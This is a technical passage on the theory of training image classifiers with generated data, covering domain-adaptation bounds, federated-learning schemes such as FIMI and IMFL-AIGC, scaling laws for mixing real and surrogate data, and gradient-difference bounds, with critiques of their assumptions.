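The bound is usually too loose to be a useful prediction of accuracy. If every generated image had a faint mark in one corner and no photograph did, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow any error, even for a classifier that ignored the mark. Estimating this distance reliably from a finite sample also requires further assumptions.

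Ben-David and colleagues therefore replaced it with a distance that counts only the sets on which two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. Their bound is

$$\text{real error}\le\text{generated error}+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that one classifier $h^*$ of that type can reach on both distributions. To prove it, note that a classifier's real error is at most the real error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on real images. That rate is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ higher than on generated images, where it cannot exceed the sum of their errors.

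One can approximate the new distance by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart, and the harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the distance. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on product reviews, training on one type of product and testing on clothing. When training on books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was above one half, so the bound allowed more errors than guessing would make. But the estimated distances ranked the sources correctly, with more distant products giving higher error.

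They also derived a bound for mixed training, which has a sharp cut-off. In an example based on the reviews, once there are about 3,130 samples of the right kind, the bound is lowest when the other source is ignored entirely. The calculation for an average has no such cut-off when the weight is adjustable, because giving the other source a small weight always helps a little. Squared bias grows with the square of the weight, so it is negligible when the weight is small, whereas the distance term in the bound grows in proportion to the weight.

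### Shared generated images in federated learning

In federated learning, a bound of this kind has to cover many devices with different data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Matching Data Synthesis for Non-IID Federated Learning*, had each device start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a network's class-relevant features matched those of a real photograph. The devices then shared these images through the server. Suppose device $k$ gives weight $\alpha$ to its own $m_k$ photographs and $1-\alpha$ to the $m$ shared images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the combined model on all devices' data is at most the average over the $K$ devices of

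$$\hat L_k+\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{\alpha^2}{m_k}+\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m}\Big)\log\tfrac{2K}{\delta}}+\alpha(\lambda_k+d_k)+(1-\alpha)(\lambda_g+d_g).$$

Here $\hat L_k$ is the device's training loss, and the square-root term bounds the random error. The distances $d_k$ and $d_g$ measure how far the device's photographs and the generated images are from the overall data, and $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_g$ are the corresponding lowest combined errors. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary federated learning.

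The experiments used 20 devices with about 2,500 photographs each, 2,000 shared images and $\alpha=0.1$. With these numbers, the bracketed sum under the square root is 0.00041, compared with 0.00040 without generated images. The random error therefore barely changes, and the bound can improve only if the generated images are closer to the overall data than a device's own photographs are. Li and colleagues argue that the generated images are closer because the shared images come from every device, but they did not measure the distances.

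The argument is plausible when each device has only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, since its own photographs then lack the other eight. In that setting, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Images made without feature matching gave 52.1%, so about half of the gain may have come simply from supplying the missing classes. (Other work on federated learning bounds the difference between gradients instead.)

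### When real and generated images barely overlap

Odunlami and colleagues studied how the images a generator fails to produce affect training on generated images alone. Their theory covers tasks with two classes and assumes that an image has the same label probabilities whether it is real or generated. This assumption rules out errors from ambiguous prompts, so generated and real data can differ only in which images they contain.

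Suppose that no kind of image is more than $C$ times as common among photographs as among generated images. Then, for any loss $g(x)\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb E_P[g(x)]=\mathbb E_Q\!\left[g(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]\le C\,\mathbb E_Q[g(x)],$$

so a small enough loss on generated images guarantees a small loss on real ones. From this they show that the real error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C(\varepsilon+r_n)}$. The number $\varepsilon$ reflects how well the chosen type of network can fit the true label probabilities, and $r_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ generated images.

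In the earlier koala example, half-hidden animals made up 30% of photographs but only about 0.5% of the images generated at a guidance scale of 7.5, so $C$ is about 60. Offsetting a factor of 60 in this bound would require $60^2$, or 3,600, times as many images. The bound is pessimistic. In a test with points in a plane, where the generated points covered the whole real region and extended beyond it, training on generated points lowered the error about as fast as training on real ones. However, the results varied much more between runs when the training set was small.

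More generated images do not help if the generator never produces some kinds of real image. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can then be almost perfect on generated images and almost as wrong as possible on the missing real ones. This can happen even when the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images is tiny. That distance is the average amount by which images must change to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if generated images were exact copies of photographs except for one slightly brighter pixel, a network could give the right label when that pixel is brighter and the wrong label otherwise, and no test on generated images would reveal it.

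Limiting how quickly the network's output can change restores a guarantee. Let the sign of a score $f(x)$ decide the class, and let $f^*(x)$ be the score that the true label probabilities would give. If the scores change by at most $L$ and $L^*$ per unit of distance between images, then the network's answer stays right within a radius of

$$\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

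around every generated image $x$ that it classifies correctly. The extra error on real images is at most the probability that a photograph lies outside all these regions. Near the boundary between the classes both scores are close to zero, so the regions are small exactly where the difficult images are.

To find out how much current generators' images overlap with real ones, the researchers took all 10,400 training photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated one image per caption. HunyuanImage 3.0 was slower and generated only 1,000 images, which brought the total to 32,200. A classifier built on V-JEPA, an existing vision network, distinguished the real images from the generated ones with almost perfect accuracy.

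Perfect separation would mean that the two distributions do not overlap. Near-perfect separation on a finite sample is weaker evidence of this, because distributions that overlap everywhere but with a very large $C$ can also produce it. According to the theory, the two situations are almost equally bad for training. The test also does not show which differences the classifier used, and some may be irrelevant to recognising a bear.

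The researchers next trained a network on correctly labelled generated images together with photographs whose labels they had inverted. The network had an error of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Nobody would train a network this way in practice, but the result proves that a network can classify generated images well and still get almost all real ones wrong.

Ordinary training gave a very different result. The link mentioned earlier between errors on generated and real images came from 90 networks of 14 types, all trained only on generated images. For Qwen-Image, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation ($r^2=0.92$). But the two errors can be highly correlated and still differ greatly in size. For example, errors of 2%, 4% and 6% on generated images would correlate perfectly with errors of 30%, 40% and 50% on real ones. The networks also ranged from very simple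 to modern designs, and a strong correlation is easier to get across such a range than among equally good networks.

These findings are compatible because a difference between real and generated images need not affect how a network recognises animals. Suppose that each image has a shape value $s$, positive for cats and negative for bears, and a mark $t$ that perfectly separates generated images ($t=1$) from photographs ($t=0$). The rule "cat if $s>0$" works on both kinds of image. A rule that reverses the answer when $t=0$ works equally well on generated images but fails on every photograph. Training only on generated images does not favour this more complicated rule, because $t$ is always 1. A network that only adds up weighted inputs cannot represent it. In such a network, the mark could at worst shift the boundary between cats and bears, which would raise the error on photographs without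 reversing every answer.

Odunlami and colleagues likewise credit the built-in tendency of neural networks and their training methods to favor some solutions over others. Why this tendency works so well is still an open question, and it does not always help. In another test with points in a plane, the researchers gradually moved the generated region away from the real one. Moving it across the class boundary removed one class from the training set, and the error rose steeply to the level of guessing. When they moved it along the boundary instead, both classes remained and the typical error stayed well below that level, even when the two regions no longer overlapped.

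Testing the classifier on a small set of real photographs gives a much better guarantee than any of these bounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the error measured on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs is within 4.3 percentage points of the true error on real photographs with at least 95% probability. This holds for any classifier and any generator, provided nobody used those 1,000 photographs to train or select the classifier.

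## Local learning error as an estimate of data quality

Testing on held-out photographs is the surest way to find out whether generated images have helped a classifier. In federated learning, however, the server has no such photographs, because the devices keep theirs private. In *Filling the Missing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted each device's error from the number of images it would train on. They used this prediction in their method, FIMI, to decide how many generated images to send to each device.

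### From the number of images to the global error

Suppose that device $i$ has $D_i^{\text{loc}}$ photographs and receives $D_i^{\text{gen}}$ generated images. Its modelled local learning error is

$$\delta_i=\alpha\,(D_i^{\text{loc}}+D_i^{\text{gen}})^{-\beta}-\gamma,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. The server cannot fit these constants to private photographs. Li and colleagues instead trained classifiers on different amounts of CINIC10, a public set of small pictures in ten classes, and fitted the curve to the resulting errors. They then used the same constants for other datasets.

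They show the fitted curve in a graph but do not give its constants. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), one of their sources for the power law, do give constants in *Machine Intelligence at the Edge with Learning Centric Power Allocation*. That paper trained a ResNet-110 on between 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and fitted an error of $8.15\,n^{-0.44}$, with no constant subtracted. This gives errors of 19.2% for 5,000 images, 14.2% for 10,000 and 7.0% for 50,000.

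FIMI next averages the local errors over all devices to get $\bar\delta$. The predicted global error after $N$ rounds of training, and the number of rounds needed to reach a given global error, are

$$\Delta=\exp\!\left(\frac{N(\bar\delta-1)}{\zeta}\right),\qquad N=\frac{\zeta\ln(1/\Delta)}{1-\bar\delta},$$

where $\zeta$ is another positive constant. In the FIMI experiments, each device had 1,250 photographs and received 333 generated images on average. As an illustration, extending Wang and colleagues' curve below its fitted range gives a local error of 35.4% for 1,250 images and 31.9% for 1,583. The number of rounds then falls by about 5%, whatever the value of $\zeta$.

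The link between local and global error comes from the theory of distributed optimisation, where local error measures how well a device solves its part of the training problem, rather than the quality of its data. *Distributed Optimization with Arbitrary Local Solvers* (2015) defines this error, $\Theta$, as 0 if the device solves its part exactly and 1 if it makes no progress. *CoCoA* (2016) proves that a number of rounds proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\Theta)$ is enough to bring the training objective within $\varepsilon$ of its best value if the objective is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point).

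FIMI replaces $\Theta$ with $\bar\delta$, but a device with ten photographs could fit them perfectly, giving $\Theta=0$, and still misclassify most new images. The formula also assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. It implies that doubling the number of rounds squares the global error, so an error of 0.2 after 200 rounds would become 0.04 after 400 with no new images, whereas in practice accuracy levels off.

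### Dividing the images among devices

The server looks for the plan that uses the least device energy while keeping the predicted global error at or below 0.2 after 200 rounds, each lasting at most 60 seconds. These limits fix the average local error, so one device can train on fewer images if another trains on more.

Extra images are expensive for a device. To finish in the same time, it must run its processor faster, and the energy per image grows with the square of the speed. The energy for computing therefore grows with the cube of the number of images, and 27% more images roughly double it. For this reason, FIMI sends more images to devices with efficient processors and good connections. If two devices have the same computing time and $\beta=0.44$, the one that needs twice the energy for the same computation ends up with about 18% fewer images in total. (The printed solution for $\delta_i$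 leaves out a $-\gamma$ that the derivation requires. Used as printed, it could still meet the error target, but not at the lowest energy.)

Each device then requests images for its smallest classes to bring them up to a common level, without using the local learning error. For example, a device with 700 images of dogs, 400 of cats and 150 of birds that may receive 450 more would ask for 100 of cats and 350 of birds, which brings both classes to 500.

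### Energy and accuracy

Li and colleagues tested FIMI with 20 devices in a simulated wireless network. A diffusion model trained on CINIC10 generated 6,659 images on the server in about seven minutes, using eight GPUs. The energy figures exclude this step. The devices trained VGG-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table shows results for the more uneven of two class splits across devices. The number of rounds is the reported training time divided by 60 seconds.

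| Training images | Rounds to 70% on CIFAR-10 | Device energy to 70% | Best accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Best accuracy, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 193 | 4,859 J | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| Photographs and generated images of each device's rarest class | 101 | 3,508 J | 79.9% | 73.4% |
| Photographs and images from a GAN, an older type of generator | 98 | 3,404 J | 79.4% | 88.5% |
| FIMI | 68 | 2,362 J | 82.2% | 91.5% |

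Each round of FIMI used about 35 joules, compared with about 25 for a round on photographs alone, but FIMI needed so many fewer rounds that total energy fell by half. With the classes divided more evenly, FIMI saved 28% of the energy, and the best CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 79.0% to 83.4%.

These results are harder to interpret because the generator was trained on CINIC10. CINIC10 includes CIFAR-10's photographs, so the generator had probably learned from the dataset it was supposed to supplement. CINIC10 also contains no traffic signs, and the paper doesn't explain how a generator trained on it produced images for GTSRB.

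### A measure of quantity

The results support adding generated images, but they do not support the error formula. All three methods with generated images used the same optimiser to set the number of images per device, and they used the same energy per round, which suggests that they trained on the same number of images. The formula therefore predicts the same error for all three, but their accuracy on traffic signs ranged from 73.4% to 91.5%. The formula does not account for which classes the images show or how good the generator is.

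The fall from 193 rounds to 68 is also much too large for the formula to explain. The modelled local error would have had to start at 65% or more, and a start at 65% would have required a drop to zero with only 27% more images per device. Most of the benefit must have come from something else, most likely the more even class shares.

If the server sent 333 pictures of random noise to each device, the predicted error would fall as much as with 333 good images. The formula also gives the same error for 1,583 generated images as for 1,583 photographs. In the FIMI experiments, however, training on generated images alone gave poor accuracy, and Qiang and colleagues found the same in their federated-learning tests.

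Because the constant is subtracted, the predicted error approaches $-\gamma$ as the dataset grows. If $\gamma$ were 0.05 and the other constants were those of Wang and colleagues, the predicted error would reach zero at about 107,000 images and then become negative. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), another of FIMI's sources for the power law, instead adds a positive constant for the error that remains however much data there is. Subtracting a constant may give a closer fit over a limited range, but the curve should not be used outside that range. For fewer than 118 images, Wang and colleagues' curve predicts an impossible error of more than 100%.

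Constants fitted on one task may also be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues found that the error curves for classifying the handwritten digits 8 and 9 followed the same trend, but those for 8 and 5 did not. They therefore advise measuring how similar two tasks are before reusing constants. Traffic signs differ from the animals and vehicles in CINIC10 much more than one digit differs from another.

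Qiang and colleagues nevertheless list local learning error among the quantities that can be used to estimate data quality. They are right if someone actually measures the error, by training on a device's images and testing on real ones, because bad images will then raise it. They are also right if someone fits separate constants for each generator from such tests. FIMI does neither. It uses one curve for every kind of image, so its local learning error is only another way of expressing the number of images. (The gradient difference, by contrast, depends on what the images contain.)

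### Counting a generated image as a fraction of a photograph

The natural repair is to give each generated image a weight $\kappa$, usually below 1, and to use a positive constant $c$ for the remaining error:

$$\delta=\alpha\,(D^{\text{loc}}+\kappa D^{\text{gen}})^{-\beta}+c.$$

To estimate $\kappa$, one first measures how the error on held-out photographs falls as the number of training photographs grows. One then trains on photographs and generated images together and finds how many photographs alone would have given the same error.

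For example, Wang and colleagues' curve, which has $c=0$, gives an error of 19.2% for 5,000 photographs. Suppose that adding 5,000 generated images lowers the measured error to 17.0%. The curve gives that error for about 6,600 photographs, so the generated images are equivalent to about 1,600 photographs and $\kappa=0.32$. If the error had risen to 20.0%, the combined set would be equivalent to about 4,560 photographs and $\kappa$ would be $-0.09$. Unlike FIMI's formula, this calculation can show that a generator is harmful.

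The measured difference between training with and without generated images may be small compared with the test's random error. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) treats the decision to add generated data as a statistical test of whether it lowers the loss on real data. In a simulation with 100 real and 50 generated training samples, one version of the test required 2,000 real test samples to produce a result. The paper compares this version with methods that build up evidence as test samples arrive. Someone with 2,000 labelled test photographs and only 100 for training would probably do better to move most of the test photographs into the training set.

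A value of $\kappa$ measured with one number of generated images does not apply to a different number. In the ImageNet experiments of Fan and colleagues, training on a million Stable Diffusion images made from captions gave about the same accuracy as training on 250,000 photographs, so each generated image was worth about a quarter of a photograph. With 64 million generated images, each was worth less than a hundredth of a photograph.

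Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive a formula that shows why. "Surrogate" data are any data from a source other than the one of interest, including generated data. For estimating the average of $d$ quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, from $n$ real and $m$ surrogate samples, their lowest possible error can be rearranged as

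$$\frac{d}{n+\dfrac{m}{1+mR/d}},$$

where $R$ is the squared bias of the surrogate source. The denominator is the number of real samples that would give the same error, so $\kappa=1/(1+mR/d)$. In the earlier example of average brightness, $d=1$ and $R=0.01$. There, 100 generated samples are worth 50 real ones, 900 are worth 90, and no number of them is worth more than $d/R=100$.

### Scaling laws for mixed data

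To reach that lowest error, the two sources need the right weights. Jain and colleagues give the surrogate data a share $q$ of the training loss and the real data the remaining $1-q$, however many samples each has. They propose that the error above the lowest achievable level is approximately

$$q^2B+\left[q^2S_m^{1/\beta}+(1-q)^2E_n^{1/\beta}\right]^{\beta}.$$

Here $E_n$ is the excess error after training on $n$ real samples alone, $B$ is the excess error after training on unlimited surrogate data alone, and $S_m$ is the further error from having only $m$ surrogate samples. To estimate these terms, one trains some models on real data and others on surrogate data, tests them all on real data, and fits a curve to each group. A bad generator therefore produces a large $B$. The formula then predicts the error for other mixtures and gives the best $q$.

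Suppose $\beta=0.44$, $E_n=0.19$ for 5,000 photographs, $S_m=0.07$ for 50,000 generated images and $B=0.10$. The predicted excess error is 19% with photographs alone and 17% with generated images alone. If the two sets are simply combined, the generated images get 91% of the weight and the predicted error is 15%. The predicted error is lowest, at about 13%, when the generated images get about 65% of the weight.

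Jain and colleagues tested the law on film reviews, survival data for cancer patients and images. The image test used CIFAR-10 as the real data and CIFAR-100, which has different pictures and classes, as the surrogate data. The law predicted the error of a nine-layer ResNet well for most mixtures. This shows that the law can hold despite a large mismatch in content, but because CIFAR-100 consists of photographs, it doesn't show that the law holds for generated images. The law assumes the same $\beta$ for both sources, although the fitted values often differed somewhat.

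With the best weight, surrogate data can help even if they are unrelated to the task. In one simulation, adding surrogate data reduced the error even though their true coefficients were at right angles to those for the real data. Pulling a noisy estimate slightly towards a fixed point can reduce its expected error even if the point is arbitrary, a result known as Stein's paradox. A small gain from generated images is therefore weak evidence that they resemble photographs, and ordinary regularisation might improve performance as much.

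In practice, people often choose the weight by convention. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) trained object detectors on 32 to 512 real images and ten times as many generated ones. Each batch was, on average, half real and half generated, so each generated image had a tenth of the influence of a real one.

The later theoretical paper *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* considers generated samples with realistic inputs but systematically wrong labels. If these samples make up a fixed share $p$ of a random mixture as the dataset grows, the error stops falling at a level proportional to $p^2$, as the term $q^2B$ would suggest. Training first on the generated samples and then only on the real ones, as in the chest X-ray experiment, removes this limit.

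The best share also depends on the kind of generated data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), mixtures with one third generated textbooks did much better than those with two thirds, but the two shares gave similar results for rephrased web pages. The paper also fitted a scaling formula to language models with a billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and predicted their loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%. These results are for text, but they show that a formula can predict well when researchers fit it to the kinds of data they will use.

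Even a well-chosen $\kappa$ treats all the information in an image as interchangeable. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied regression with correctly labelled data from several sources. In their model, a source gives more information about a feature if it has more samples, less noise and more variation in that feature. Ten thousand koala portraits could therefore be as useful as thousands of photographs for learning what a koala's face looks like, but almost useless for learning to recognise a koala behind leaves. Wu and colleagues also proved that mixing two sources can make the error fall at a faster rate than either source alone, but only for certain combinations of their sizes and the features in which they vary.

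## Bounds on the gradient difference between real and generated data

The gradient difference between two datasets is the norm of the difference between their loss gradients at the same model weights. Unlike FIMI's error formula, it depends on what the images show. *IMFL-AIGC* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to set payments in federated learning. The server pays devices to take part, and pays more for data whose gradients are close to those of all the devices' data combined.

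Training uses images only through their gradients, so a limit on the gradient difference also limits how far apart two training runs can drift. Suppose two copies of a model start from the same weights and each takes a step of size $\eta$ on a different dataset. If the gradients differ by at most $\lambda$, the weights then differ by at most $\eta\lambda$. From the second step on, the gradients also differ because the weights do. If a gradient changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance between the weights, the gap after $h$ steps is at most

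$$\lambda\,\frac{(1+\eta\rho)^h-1}{\rho}.$$

Huang and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at 16.94 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. With this value and $\eta=0.01$, the bound after ten steps is $0.22\lambda$, more than twice the $0.10\lambda$ that ten independent steps would add up to.

### A device's own photographs

Let $p_i$ be the share of class $i$ in all the data, $p_i^k$ its share on device $k$, and $g_i$ the average gradient of real images of that class. The overall gradient is $\sum_i p_i g_i$. If the device's pictures of each class are typical of that class, its own gradient is $\sum_i p_i^k g_i$, and the difference satisfies

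$$\Big\|\sum_i (p_i^k-p_i)\,g_i\Big\|\le\sum_i|p_i^k-p_i|\,\|g_i\|\le \mathrm{EMD}_k\cdot g_{\text{data}}=\lambda_k.$$

Here $\mathrm{EMD}_k$ is the class-share distance and $g_{\text{data}}$ is the largest of the norms $\|g_i\|$. (The printed definition of $g_{\text{data}}$ lacks the gradient symbol, but the experiments use gradient norms.)

Unlike this bound, the loss of accuracy does not grow in proportion to the class-share distance. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* divided CIFAR-10 among ten devices in increasingly uneven ways and trained a small convolutional network for 500 rounds.

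| Class-share distance | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.764 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test accuracy | 81.0% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 73.8% | 54.4% | 44.0% |

Halving the distance from 1.44 to 0.72 gained about six points, while lowering it by only 2%, from 1.8 to 1.764, gained ten. Each device had 5,000 images, so a distance of 1.764 could mean ten images from each of nine classes and 4,910 from the tenth. A few examples of a missing class evidently help far more than the same number added later, and $\lambda_k$ does not reflect this.

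### Filling the missing classes

In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, a device generates images for the classes it has too few of and deletes surplus photographs from the others, so its dataset stays the same size. If there are ten equally common classes, a device that starts with 500 photographs, all of cats, would keep 50 of them and generate 50 images for each of the other nine classes.

Let $I$ be the set of classes that are short on device $k$, let $s_i=p_i-p_i^k$ be the shortage in class $i$, and let $\tilde g_i$ be the average gradient of generated images of that class. The gradient of the filled dataset is

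$$\sum_{i\in I}\left(p_i^k g_i+s_i\tilde g_i\right)+\sum_{i\notin I}p_i g_i.$$

Subtracting the overall gradient leaves only the generated images' errors:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in I}s_i(\tilde g_i-g_i)\Big\|\le\frac{\mathrm{EMD}_k}{2}\cdot g_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_k^A,$$

where $g_{\text{diff}}$ is the largest difference $\|\tilde g_i-g_i\|$ over the classes.

The factor of one half appears because the class-share distance counts every mismatch twice, once as a shortage and once as a surplus. The device with only cats has a distance of 1.8 but has to generate only 90% of its images. Half the class-share distance is therefore the generated share of the filled dataset. (It is also the earth mover's distance in the strict sense, if moving an image between any two classes costs 1.)

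The loss that Huang and colleagues give for the filled dataset leaves out $p_i^k g_i$, the term for a device's real images in classes it has supplemented with generated ones. Without this term, the class weights add up to less than 1. For example, if cats make up 5% of a device's photographs and it generates another 5%, the loss counts only the generated cats. Their bound does not follow from the loss as written, but it does once the term is restored, so the omission looks like a slip in the write-up. The omission makes no difference for a device that has no real images of the classes it supplements.

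### The ratio of the two bounds

Dividing the second bound by the first removes the class-share distance and leaves

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda_k^A}{\lambda_k}=\frac{g_{\text{diff}}}{2g_{\text{data}}}.$$

Huang and colleagues take a value below 1 to mean that generated images improve a device's data. They measured both quantities on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

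| Dataset | $g_{\text{diff}}$ | $g_{\text{data}}$ | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.05 | 2.45 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| GTSRB | 12.07 | 16.51 | 0.37 |

All three values are well below 1, but that is very easy to achieve. By the triangle inequality, $g_{\text{diff}}$ cannot exceed the largest generated gradient plus the largest real one. So if the generated gradients are no larger than $g_{\text{data}}$, $\theta$ cannot exceed 1, whatever the images show. If the generated gradients were the same length as the real ones but at right angles to them, the model would learn nothing about the real classes, yet $\theta$ would be $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$.

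The next table gives both bounds for CIFAR-10 devices that hold equal numbers of images from some of the ten classes. The fourth column gives the range of gradient differences that Huang and colleagues assigned to such devices after recording the largest values in short training runs on photographs.

| Classes on the device | Class-share distance | $\lambda_k$, photographs only | Range from measurements | $\lambda_k^A$, after filling |
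|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.15 | 0.76–2 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.80 | 0.76–2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0–0.15 | 0 |

For three or five classes, the bound on photographs is more than three times the top of the measured range. With all ten classes it is too low, because a finite sample of a class never has exactly the average gradient of that class. (The convergence theorem below handles this sampling error separately.)

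Because the first bound is so loose, the ratio of the bounds exaggerates the benefit of filling. For a device with five classes, the measured difference is about 0.5, and the second bound guarantees a difference of at most 0.27 after filling, a reduction of a little under half. The payment scheme instead multiplies the measured 0.5 by $\theta$ to get 0.08, which the derivation does not guarantee. It pays a share $1-\lambda_k/\lambda_{\max}$ of the full rate, with $\lambda_{\max}=2$ for CIFAR-10, so the device would receive 75% for its own photographs and 96% after filling. Using the guaranteed 0.27 would give only 87%.

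The second bound is also loose, because it applies the largest gradient difference of any class to all the generated data. Suppose the generator produces the wrong kind of image for one class name, so that the gradient difference is 2.0 for that class and 0.3 for each of the others. A device that needs generated images for this class and eight others, each making up a tenth of its data, has $\lambda_k^A=0.9\times2.0=1.8$. Weighting each class's difference by its share of the data and adding the results gives $0.1\times2.0+0.8\times0.3=0.44$. The server could also use the per-class differences to identify which class to stop generating.

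### Estimating the quantities before training

Huang and colleagues propose that the server publish a small set of real images with equal numbers from every class. The server runs the untrained model on this set, computes the average gradient for each class, and takes the largest norm as $g_{\text{data}}$. It then computes the same averages for generated images and takes the largest difference between the real and generated gradients of the same class as $g_{\text{diff}}$. Each device estimates its own $\lambda_k$ by comparing the gradient of its photographs with that of the public set, so the photographs never leave the device.

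A small public set may be too noisy to estimate $g_{\text{diff}}$. In their convergence analysis, the sampling error of a gradient from $B$ images is at most $\psi/\sqrt B$, with $\psi=10$ for CIFAR-10. At that limit, the error with 100 public images per class would be 1.0, almost twice the $g_{\text{diff}}$ they report. Reducing it to a quarter of $g_{\text{diff}}$ would take about 5,500 images per class, more than CIFAR-10 has for training. The real error may well be smaller, but the server would have to check. If it had enough public images for a reliable estimate, the server could also train a classifier with and without the generated images and compare the two on real photographs. Comparing gradients takes far less computation and can be done before training.

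Gradients at the start of training may also understate the difference between real and generated data. A new network first learns coarse differences, such as the blue background behind most aeroplanes, and generated images usually get those right. Fine detail probably matters more later. The reported values of $g_{\text{data}}$ and $g_{\text{diff}}$ are the largest that Huang and colleagues recorded in about 20 rounds, not the maxima over all possible weights, and the two may come from different rounds. As the real gradient shrinks, the difference could become much larger relative to it.

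*FedLAP-DP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly the gradients on real and artificial images can diverge during training. Each device adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images until their gradients match those of its photographs, and the server then trains on the artificial images. At first the loss falls on both the photographs and the artificial images, but the two losses diverge as the weights move away from those at which the gradients matched. The server therefore trains only within a certain distance of the starting weights, after which the devices make new images. This is an extreme case, because the images are few and fitted to one set of weights, whereas a text-to-image generator makes pictures without reference to any classifier.

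### A floor that more rounds do not remove

Near the minimum of the real loss, the gradient from real images is close to zero, but the gradient from generated images may not be. Training on the mixture converges where the two gradients cancel out, and further rounds do not bring the weights any closer to the real minimum.

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for federated learning. After $T$ rounds of $h$ local steps each, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most

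$$\phi^{hT}\Theta+(1-\phi^{hT})\,C\Lambda,\qquad C=\frac{\beta\left[(1+\eta\rho)^h-1\right]}{\rho\,(1-\phi^h)}.$$

$\Theta$ is the excess loss at the start. $\Lambda$ is the average over devices of $\psi/\sqrt{B_k}+\lambda_k$, where $B_k$ is the number of images per step. On devices that use generated images, $\lambda_k^A$ replaces $\lambda_k$. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. $C$ contains the formula for the drift between two training runs, because each device drifts away from the overall solution during its $h$ steps. Since $\phi=1-2\mu\eta+2\mu\rho\eta^2$ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and the bound approaches $C\Lambda$.

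For CIFAR-10 the estimates are $\mu=2.53$ and $\beta=0.28$. With ten local steps of size 0.01 and 40 images per step, the floor is 0.85 if every device holds photographs of only one class, and 0.37 if every device fills in the other nine classes with generated images. For comparison, guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Filling lowers the gradient bound by 85% but the floor by only 56%, because the sampling error stays the same. The first term shrinks to 0.02% of its initial size within 20 rounds, which is far too fast for a neural network. In the FIMI experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers needed 68 to 193 rounds to reach 70% accuracy.

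Like FIMI's formula, the theorem assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. *Aegis* (2026) makes the same assumption to prove a similar result for a privacy method that uses artificial medical data, but treats its theorem as a guide to design rather than a guarantee for deep networks. The assumptions of Huang and colleagues also conflict, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit away from its minimum, while $\beta$ is supposed to limit its slope everywhere. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.28 with the classes divided evenly. If that limit held on every device, two gradients would differ by at most 0.56, but the measured differences for the most uneven devices go up to 2.

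A floor can also appear without convexity. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) assumes only that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which some large networks satisfy near their starting weights. If the difference between the gradients of real and generated text is bounded, the proof again leaves a remainder that further training steps do not remove. However, the proof requires this difference to be smaller than the real gradient, a condition that is likely to fail late in training.

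### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A missing class and a faulty generated image have very different effects when the server averages the devices' updates, but the theorem does not distinguish between them because both enter $\Lambda$ as gradient differences.

Suppose one device has only cats and another only dogs, with equal numbers of images. Each device's gradient is far from the gradient over all the images, but the average of the two equals it. If the devices take a single step per round, the server's update is the same as if it had all the photographs in one place, so the uneven classes create no error floor. They do harm only when devices take many steps before averaging. Now suppose each device fills half its dataset with generated images of the other animal, and the generator gives cats and dogs the same unrealistic fur. If this shifts the gradient of each generated image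 by $e$, both devices' gradients are off by $e/2$ in the same direction. Their average is off by the same amount, and averaging more often does not reduce this error.

$\theta$ favours generated images because it compares an error that partly cancels with one that may not cancel at all. The comparison is fairest for devices that take many local steps between averages.

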